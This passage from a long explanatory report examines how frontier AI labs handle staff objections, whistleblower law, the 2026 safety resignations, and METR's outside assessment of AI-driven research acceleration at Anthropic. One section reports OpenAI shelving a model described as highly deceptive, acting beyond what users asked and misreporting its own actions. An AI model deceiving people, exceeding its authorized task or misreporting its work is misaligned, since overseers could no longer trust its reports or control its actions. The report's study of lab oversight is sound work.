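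The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. With the private channel, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although Lee and colleagues had expected that hiding the source of an objection would protect them. Hiding the source may also remove the sincerity that made Nemeth's dissenters effective.

The researchers assigned the ranks at random, so no junior participant risked a real career, and they mainly measured people's feelings and participation. The results therefore do not establish that AI support leads to better decisions. But Lee and colleagues point out that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because an unusual opinion identifies its owner, and a lab would have the same problem. If only two people at a lab understand a certain test, colleagues can easily narrow down who wrote an unsigned complaint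 about it.

### A formal process that has to answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has spent decades refining a process for objections from its staff. An employee who disagrees with an agency decision on a technical or policy matter first tries to settle the disagreement informally. If that fails, the employee can file a differing professional opinion, a written statement of the disagreement and its possible consequences.

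A senior manager then sets up a review panel, normally of three people who were not involved in the decision. The employee can nominate candidates for one seat. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report. The manager must give the employee a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a higher level. Agency rules forbid retaliation, and the agency can publish the case file if the employee wants it to.

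The agency has a separate process for decisions it has not yet made. Employees who will not agree to a draft document can write down their reasons, and a manager must respond in writing. The objection and the response then stay with the document as it moves up to the person who signs it. Under a similar rule at a lab, whoever approved a release would have read the strongest objection in the objector's own words rather than a manager's softer summary.

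An organization can answer an employee's objection and still reject it. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant more than its license allowed, and that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown it was safe. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected Peck's appeal in 2014. The process gave reasons that outside experts could check, which most employees don't get. But the reviewers all worked for the agency whose decision Peck was challenging, so they may have shared its assumptions.

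*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a hypothetical government program to build AGI. Technical staff would have a dissent channel that had to resolve their concerns, not just record them, and a surrogate could argue the case while the objector stayed anonymous. A surrogate might avoid the drawback of Lee's disguised messages, since everyone would know that a real person held the view.

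The proposal also covers emergencies, when a panel would be far too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. An AI lab may need to be even faster. By one account of events at OpenAI in 2026, monitors raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours.

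### What the labs promise their staff

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking its own safety rules. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. The officer was a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so most reports would go to one of the people who had made the decisions. This lets objections reach the leaders directly, but employees might hesitate to criticize one founder to another.

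OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and published a policy on raising concerns that October. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets employees use that policy to report violations of the framework or problems with how the company applies it. In its code of conduct, Google forbids retaliation and tells employees to speak up, but the code covers misconduct generally and has no special procedure for a disputed model release.

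All of these channels work best for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks a lab followed its rules and still made a dangerous decision has a harder case to make, because there may be nothing to investigate. The nuclear agency's process covers this kind of professional disagreement.

The labs' promises to employees who raise objections are fairly new. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar clauses. Both companies said they would not enforce these clauses. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and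 for the right to go public if those channels failed.

### Whistleblower law

California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A frontier lab may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The same protection covers reports of violations of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

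Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors on all reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. The briefings give directors a source of information that the founders do not control, but a lab could release a model weeks before its directors learned that a tester had objected.

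Other laws protect different people for different kinds of report:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Not covered |
| The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, such as Google's parent and, since November 2026, Anthropic | Suspected fraud against shareholders and certain other frauds | Not covered, according to the appeals court responsible for California |
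| The EU's whistleblower directive, with its AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public |

Federal law specifically protects nuclear power and aviation workers who raise safety concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would do the same for AI workers, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. For now, Anthropic's share sale may have added more to its employees' federal protection than the bill has. If the company misled investors about its safety testing, an employee who reported this could have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but an employee who only thought the testing was inadequate probably would not.

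In November 2025, the EU opened an online channel for reports about AI companies. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act. It is less clear how much these measures help someone working for an American lab in San Francisco.

### The resignations of 2026

The best-known objectors of 2026 did not rely on any of these channels. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions about risk alone.

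His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

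Hubinger's reply suggests that a senior employee can say alarming things about Anthropic and keep the job. It is weaker evidence that the founders tolerate dissent, because Amodei, the chief executive, also describes AI's dangers as existential. An employee who said that Anthropic should not release its next model would be opposing him. Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI research vice president Aidan Clark wrote publicly of wondering for the first time "if things are moving too fast", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

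David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on October 3. His objection seems to have been mainly to how the company makes decisions. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches (Afreen, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this guarantees failures that get bigger as its systems improve. He wanted labs to operate more like nuclear plants, with enough backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

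Robinson called his colleagues smart and hardworking and did not accuse them of bad faith, but he said the company "sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). A Chinese summary of his essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe and had concluded that the pressure for safety must come from outside. The summary also reports the two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping a training run.

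OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures Robinson described, but not his complaint that the pace left no time to consider larger changes.

When Robinson resigned after only three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Few of his colleagues can have remembered why OpenAI accepted a given risk in 2023, and his departure left one fewer person who could. Bot Mutiny also notes reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no known link to his departure. Even if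 the dismissals were justified, colleagues who cannot see the evidence might become more careful about what they say.

Yoshua Bengio then urged others to leave too. In an open letter of October 8, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), he told researchers that safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He also granted that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit AI lab that wants to recruit such people, so he has an interest in the matter, though he founded the lab because he already held these views.

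### Whether leaving puts pressure on the leaders

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to an organization in decline. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can get leaders' attention, and the threat of it can make them listen to complaints. But the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the most, often leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient partly because their most demanding customers had switched to trucks.

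Anthropic exists because its founders left OpenAI together. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor with a stronger emphasis on safety, but it also removed seven people who might have argued for caution there. Competition between the two companies is now one of the main reasons each gives for not slowing down alone. A researcher who leaves the industry, as Coxon did, at least does not add to that competition.

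Benjamin Schneider's *The People Make the Place* (1987) explains how departures can change a company. People join organizations that suit them, organizations hire people who seem to fit, and those who do not fit tend to leave. Schneider predicted that this process, which he called attraction, selection and attrition, would make an organization's members more alike over time. He and colleagues later studied about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations and found that their personalities were more similar within organizations than chance would predict. The study measured personality rather than beliefs about AI risk, but sorting by belief may be stronger, because joining a lab requires some opinion about whether its work should be done.

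The proportion of employees who doubt a lab's approach can fall even if hiring is unbiased. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have serious doubts. Each year 25% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and 20% of the new hires are doubters. The proportion of doubters would fall from 20% to about 14% after three years and eventually to about 9%.

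When employees with doubts leave, those who stay also lose allies. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room did. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. After a respected safety researcher leaves a lab, the next employee with the same worry may have to raise it alone.

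Staying also has drawbacks. Hirschman described how officials who opposed the Vietnam War became accepted dissenters within President Johnson's administration. Colleagues expected their objections and could discount them in advance. Johnson reportedly greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A lab's leaders could treat a well-known pessimist the same way. Coxon told Time magazine, as quoted by Bengio, that many who stay feel "almost resignation" about the race and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, few employees may object to anything specific even at a lab where many are worried.

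Some employees leave and later return with more power. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation and the board's safety committee on September 9, 2026, according to 新智元. As a director, he can take part in blocking a release, which he could not do as an employee. Most people who resign lose their access for good.

The pressure that departures put on leaders depends on who leaves and how many leave together. A lab can replace one researcher, but if 50 people who understood its largest training runs set conditions for staying, its leaders would have to take them seriously. Founders who have worked together for years are less exposed to this pressure than leaders who depend on recent recruits, because the people they most want to keep are their fellow founders. An objection from a founder should therefore carry the most weight, but no Anthropic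 founder has publicly threatened to leave over safety.

### Objections that changed a decision

Employees at a large AI company had their clearest success when they combined protest with resignations. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterward published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped the commitment on weapons in 2025, less than seven years later.

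OpenAI's 2024 reversal on its exit agreements is another example. Employees complained internally, and one had given up his claim to his shares rather than sign, but the company acted only after a journalist reported the terms. Neither case concerned the safety of a particular model.

An employee can also go around the chief executive to the board. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that Ilya Sutskever did this in 2023, when he told three directors that Altman should not control AGI. The closest example of a dispute about one model comes from Mira Murati, who testified that she made sure a model went through OpenAI's review after Altman had told her it could skip the process. This changed the procedure but may not have changed the decision to release the model.

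OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent candidate for a case in which employees' objections reached the leaders. The company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

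Giving up a planned product is a sacrifice, so this is evidence that bad news can reach OpenAI's leaders and change what they do. It is less clear that anyone had to object, because the company explained the decision by test results, and an employee can report that a product failed a known standard without having to argue against releasing it. A tester who still has doubts after the tests pass is in a harder position.

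Public pressure may have contributed to the cancellation, which came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when both labs were under intense scrutiny. But OpenAI had already announced in August that it was slowing down, so Coxon's posts cannot have started that change. Robinson published his criticism five days after the company confirmed the cancellation, which suggests that one good decision had not changed his view of how the company usually makes decisions.

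Successful objections are probably more common than the public record suggests. If a tester persuades a founder to delay a model by two weeks, nobody resigns and no journalist hears about it. The labs could make the record more complete by publishing how many safety objections their staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how long the leaders took to answer. SB 53 already requires the larger labs to keep their directors informed about reports made through the law's reporting channel, so those labs should have some of these figures.

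## How outside judgments enter decisions about risk

Directors who learn that a tester objected to a release still have to work out whether the tester was right, and few of them can check the evidence themselves. They can ask for an outside judgment, which is an assessment of risk by people who neither work for the lab nor answer to its leaders. If an outsider's errors are unrelated to the founders' errors, one outside opinion can raise the effective number of judges more than any number of extra insiders would. But an outside judgment helps only if the outsider sees the relevant evidence and the leaders give the judgment enough weight.

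### From choosing a reviewer to changing a decision

A lab can weaken an outside review by choosing a reviewer who is unlikely to object, holding back important evidence, or limiting what the reviewer can publish. Even a frank review may achieve little if nobody has to answer it, or if it arrives after the decision. The three largest labs differ on most of these points:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
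|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers include | METR | METR | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| What they have seen | Unredacted risk reports, internal data, staff interviews | Models before release, some of their reasoning, answers to a checklist | Mainly models before release |
| What they can publish | Their conclusions, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Their own report, which OpenAI had to approve in the case of GPT-5 | Google DeepMind usually summarizes the results itself |
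| Directors who oversee safety | Safety and risk committee | Safety and Security Committee | No board of its own |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive or the committee | Internal councils or Google's leaders |

All three labs choose their own reviewers. California's SB 53 requires large labs to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, calls for independent evaluators in many cases but lets the lab choose them. The rules for financial accounts are stricter. At companies listed in the United States, which now include Anthropic, a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, not the managers whose figures are being checked.

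A field experiment suggests that this difference matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of who picks the auditor.

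METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, took no payment for its 2026 work at Anthropic. But it has received access to models, and free use of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Because METR depends on invitations from the companies it reviews, it has a reason to soften its criticism. It has still criticized Anthropic's reports publicly, and Anthropic has kept inviting it back.

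Anthropic has probably given outside reviewers the most information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted and redacted drafts of its argument that its models were safe, so METR could examine the company's reasoning as well as the models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

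Redactions do not always remove important information. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5, but METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected its conclusions. The cuts covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, and none of them withheld information important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

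Reviews have had a clearer effect on what labs write than on what they release. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated three weeks apart, and expected the company to revise the public version to match the second. That revision would improve the record, but the model was already on sale.

### Board safety committees

A reviewer's findings can change a decision only if someone with the power to act takes them up. At Anthropic, the natural place for that is the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills. Narasimhan is a physician who ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive, so he knows how regulators question a company's own safety data. Neither he nor Liddell has a background in AI research, so they could struggle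 to notice what a briefing leaves out.

KSL identifies Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as the board's lead independent director. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies Daniela Amodei, a founder of the company, as the board's chair. The committee therefore reports to a board chaired by someone it may need to contradict.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more technical expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, studies how to make machine-learning systems hard to fool, and Paul Christiano is now a member too. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member, but he left it four months later. Since the company's reorganization in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model is within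 the company's risk thresholds.

That is a stronger formal power than Anthropic's committee is known to have. It is hard to tell how much difference this power makes, because a committee that quietly persuaded Altman to wait a month would leave no public trace.

Google DeepMind's councils consist of Google employees. Above them, the audit and compliance committee of Alphabet's board oversees major risks across the group, from privacy to financial reporting. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if a model reaches a warning level and poses a serious risk that the company has not brought under control, but insiders will have judged the danger before governments are told.

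### Why leaders discount advice

People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, even when they have no stake in the answer. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. Participants moved toward the advice but stayed closer to their original answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested this was because people can recall the reasons for their own opinions but cannot see the adviser's. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, so after one false alarm, people may take a reviewer's next warning less seriously.

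Mildly discounting an outsider's judgment does little harm, but heavily discounting it loses most of the benefit. Suppose a founder and an outsider are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Averaging their opinions evenly reduces the error variance by 50% compared with the founder's opinion alone. Giving the outsider only 30% of the weight still reduces it by 42%, but giving the outsider 10% reduces it by only 18%.

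Power seems to make people give less weight to advice. Kelly See and colleagues reported four studies in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). In one, working professionals with more power took less advice, as rated by their coworkers. In two experiments, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful, and these participants also gave advice less weight. Greater confidence in their own judgment explained part of the difference. In the last experiment, the more powerful participants were also less accurate.

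Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found in 2012 that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices, while others gave more weight to the experts. Those who felt powerful discounted advice less when they were made to feel that they were cooperating with their advisers. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other work, which Gino denies, so See's study is safer to rely on.

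Feeling powerful for a few minutes in an experiment is very different from running a company for six years. Founders have had more time to grow confident, but also more time to learn which outsiders are worth listening to. They may reasonably give little weight to a critic who has never trained a large model. The research is more worrying when a reviewer has seen the same data as the founders and reached a different conclusion.

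### What a newcomer changes

An outsider can improve a group's decision even if the group never takes the outsider's advice. In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale asked members of fraternities and sororities to solve a murder mystery. Three people from the same house discussed the case for a few minutes, and then a fourth joined them. Groups named the right suspect 60% of the time when the fourth person came from a different house, compared with 29% when that person came from their own.

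The more accurate groups were less confident in their answer and thought they had worked together less well, so a leader who judged meetings by how smoothly they went would have preferred the less accurate ones.

The better results came from the existing members, who seem to have worked harder on disagreements when a stranger was present, rather than from new ideas the outsiders brought. If you disagree with two friends and a stranger takes your side, you have to explain an awkward difference, which means going back to the evidence.

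On this account, Narasimhan and Liddell could improve a discussion among Anthropic's founders without knowing much about AI, but only if they are there before the founders have settled the question among themselves. The experiment lasted less than an hour, and a director who stays for years stops being a stranger, so the effect may fade. In the long-standing engineering groups Katz studied, newcomers ended up communicating about as little as the veterans did.

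### Staff surveys as evidence about thresholds

Labs also ask their own employees whether a model has crossed a threshold, which involves more people in the judgment but no outsiders. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. As models approached the top scores on the tests meant to rule out this ability, the company relied more on asking staff.

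For the system card (safety report) of Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. They estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of 2 and a mean of about 3.2. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card three months later, Anthropic asked 16 employees, and none expected that model to be able to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

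The survey's 18 respondents all agreed, but if they were a random sample of similar employees, up to about 15% of the whole group could still have disagreed. A more basic problem is that colleagues who use the same model for similar work can misjudge it in the same way. Employees who own shares also have a reason not to report that a threshold has been crossed, though people who are proud of a model may exaggerate what it can do.

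Anthropic used another staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before automating all of it. In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen.

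METR had its own reason to distrust self-reports. In a trial in early 2025, it had 16 experienced software developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful they are today, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether they got faster or slower.

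OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is also partly about how much help researchers get. One level in its April 2025 framework is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In its system cards, OpenAI has mostly relied on tests, such as whether a model can reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made, though a survey would be an obvious way to measure how much help researchers get.

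By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more objective measure, that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean a better model.

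A 12-fold increase in individual speed could be consistent with a much smaller increase in the company's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a case where AI doubles the overall rate at which models improve while the growth in computing power stays the same. Better methods then have to arrive two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. The model is very simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

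### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest known case of an outside judgment at a frontier lab concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for this, because a lab whose models improve much faster has less time to notice and fix what is wrong with them. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach the threshold in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" its models to make two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend likely to accelerate further.

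In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

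Anthropic let METR staff work at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and examined internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them, but did not ask to try those models themselves. METR decided on its own methods and conclusions.

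Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; the team would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
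| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These figures don't show whether the true number is above or below 2. The index estimate and its interval, taken at face value, imply a roughly 40% chance that it is above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is greater.

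METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. It thought other factors, such as hiring, probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Its actual pace was twice the old rate, but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with both baselines, which may be one reason well-informed people disagree about the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, compared the current pace with the old rate and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

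In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

### What the outside view added

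METR gave the public a better account of how uncertain Anthropic was. Readers of the August report could have concluded that the company was well below its threshold. After November 5 they knew that its private estimate was almost at the threshold, and that experts with access to the data disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

The assessment also bears on whether lab insiders agree with one another because they know more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks with internal evidence, most of its members reached a higher figure than Anthropic had given the public. This counts in favor of the insiders, since outsiders moved toward their view after seeing the same evidence. The support would have been stronger coming from skeptical academics, because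 people who work at METR already take fast progress seriously.

METR's judgment was not fully independent of Anthropic's. Its staff chose their own analysis but used the company's data, and they talked to the company's researchers about what the numbers meant. If Anthropic's benchmarks exaggerate progress on the open-ended parts of research, METR could easily have overestimated that progress too.

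METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. This is a serious safety argument, because a report that helped every lab go faster would increase the danger it described. But a company protecting trade secrets would give the same explanation, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

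Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company on X. Brinsa describes him as its responsible scaling officer, the person who answers for its safety thresholds. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, had taken over that post in 2024. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they cannot see the adviser's reasons. Their explanation suggests that redaction made officials, rival labs and the public more likely than Anthropic's leaders to discount METR's findings, because only the leaders could see METR's reasons. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

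Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would solve part of the problem, because legislators could read the full evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as they kept it secret.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR finished its work, so its changing position appears in a series of dated filings and reports:

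- On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 5, METR published its assessment and its review of the August report.
- On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
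- On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic had made most of the change before METR published its assessment, so the timing of the declaration, five days after the assessment, does not show that METR forced the change. METR could still have influenced Anthropic before publication, because its staff had finished their work at the company on October 29 and Anthropic had to read the assessment to redact it.

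New results from unreleased models could have produced the same sequence. Lawyers worried about misleading investors could have too, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose a risk early. If McCandlish's account is right, the company and METR may have reached similar conclusions from the same data. Only Anthropic's internal discussions could show which of these mattered most.

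It is also unclear how to interpret a threshold that counts as met because a developer expects to cross it. Acting on a forecast is more cautious, because benchmark scores confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But the wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to decide whether it had already crossed the threshold in July, as METR thought plausible. A forecast is also harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state the speed it expected. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

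The declaration has had a clearer effect on what Anthropic must report than on what it may build. Zinner writes that the policy calls for better records of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of the alignment of Anthropic's models, and risk reports subject to outside review. Anthropic recommends more demanding steps to the whole industry but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Nothing in METR's findings called for withdrawing a model, so Anthropic was not ignoring its reviewer by continuing to release them. A review that advised against a launch would be a harder test of whether outside judgments affect the company's decisions.

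### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

Google DeepMind has published an assessment of itself on the same question and reached a different answer. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

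Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded quite different in an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International, which describes him as the lab's chief, reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The lab may have sped up after it collected the data for the October report. AI could also be doing a lot of the work without changing the trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. Anthropic made a similar point in August, when it wrote that its models had been a key factor in sustaining an earlier speed-up.

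A lab's statements may also depend on the occasion. A finding of no acceleration is convenient in a safety report, and a remark about AI improving itself is good publicity in an interview about new products. These incentives don't make the statements false, but they are a reason to get an outside opinion.

The amount of code that AI writes is not enough to determine its effect on progress. In August, Anthropic also reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but METR still needed eleven weeks and much other data to estimate the effect on progress. An evaluator with similar access to Google DeepMind could plot the scores of the lab's unreleased models against the dates when staff began using them, to see whether the steady trend in the October report continued through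 November.
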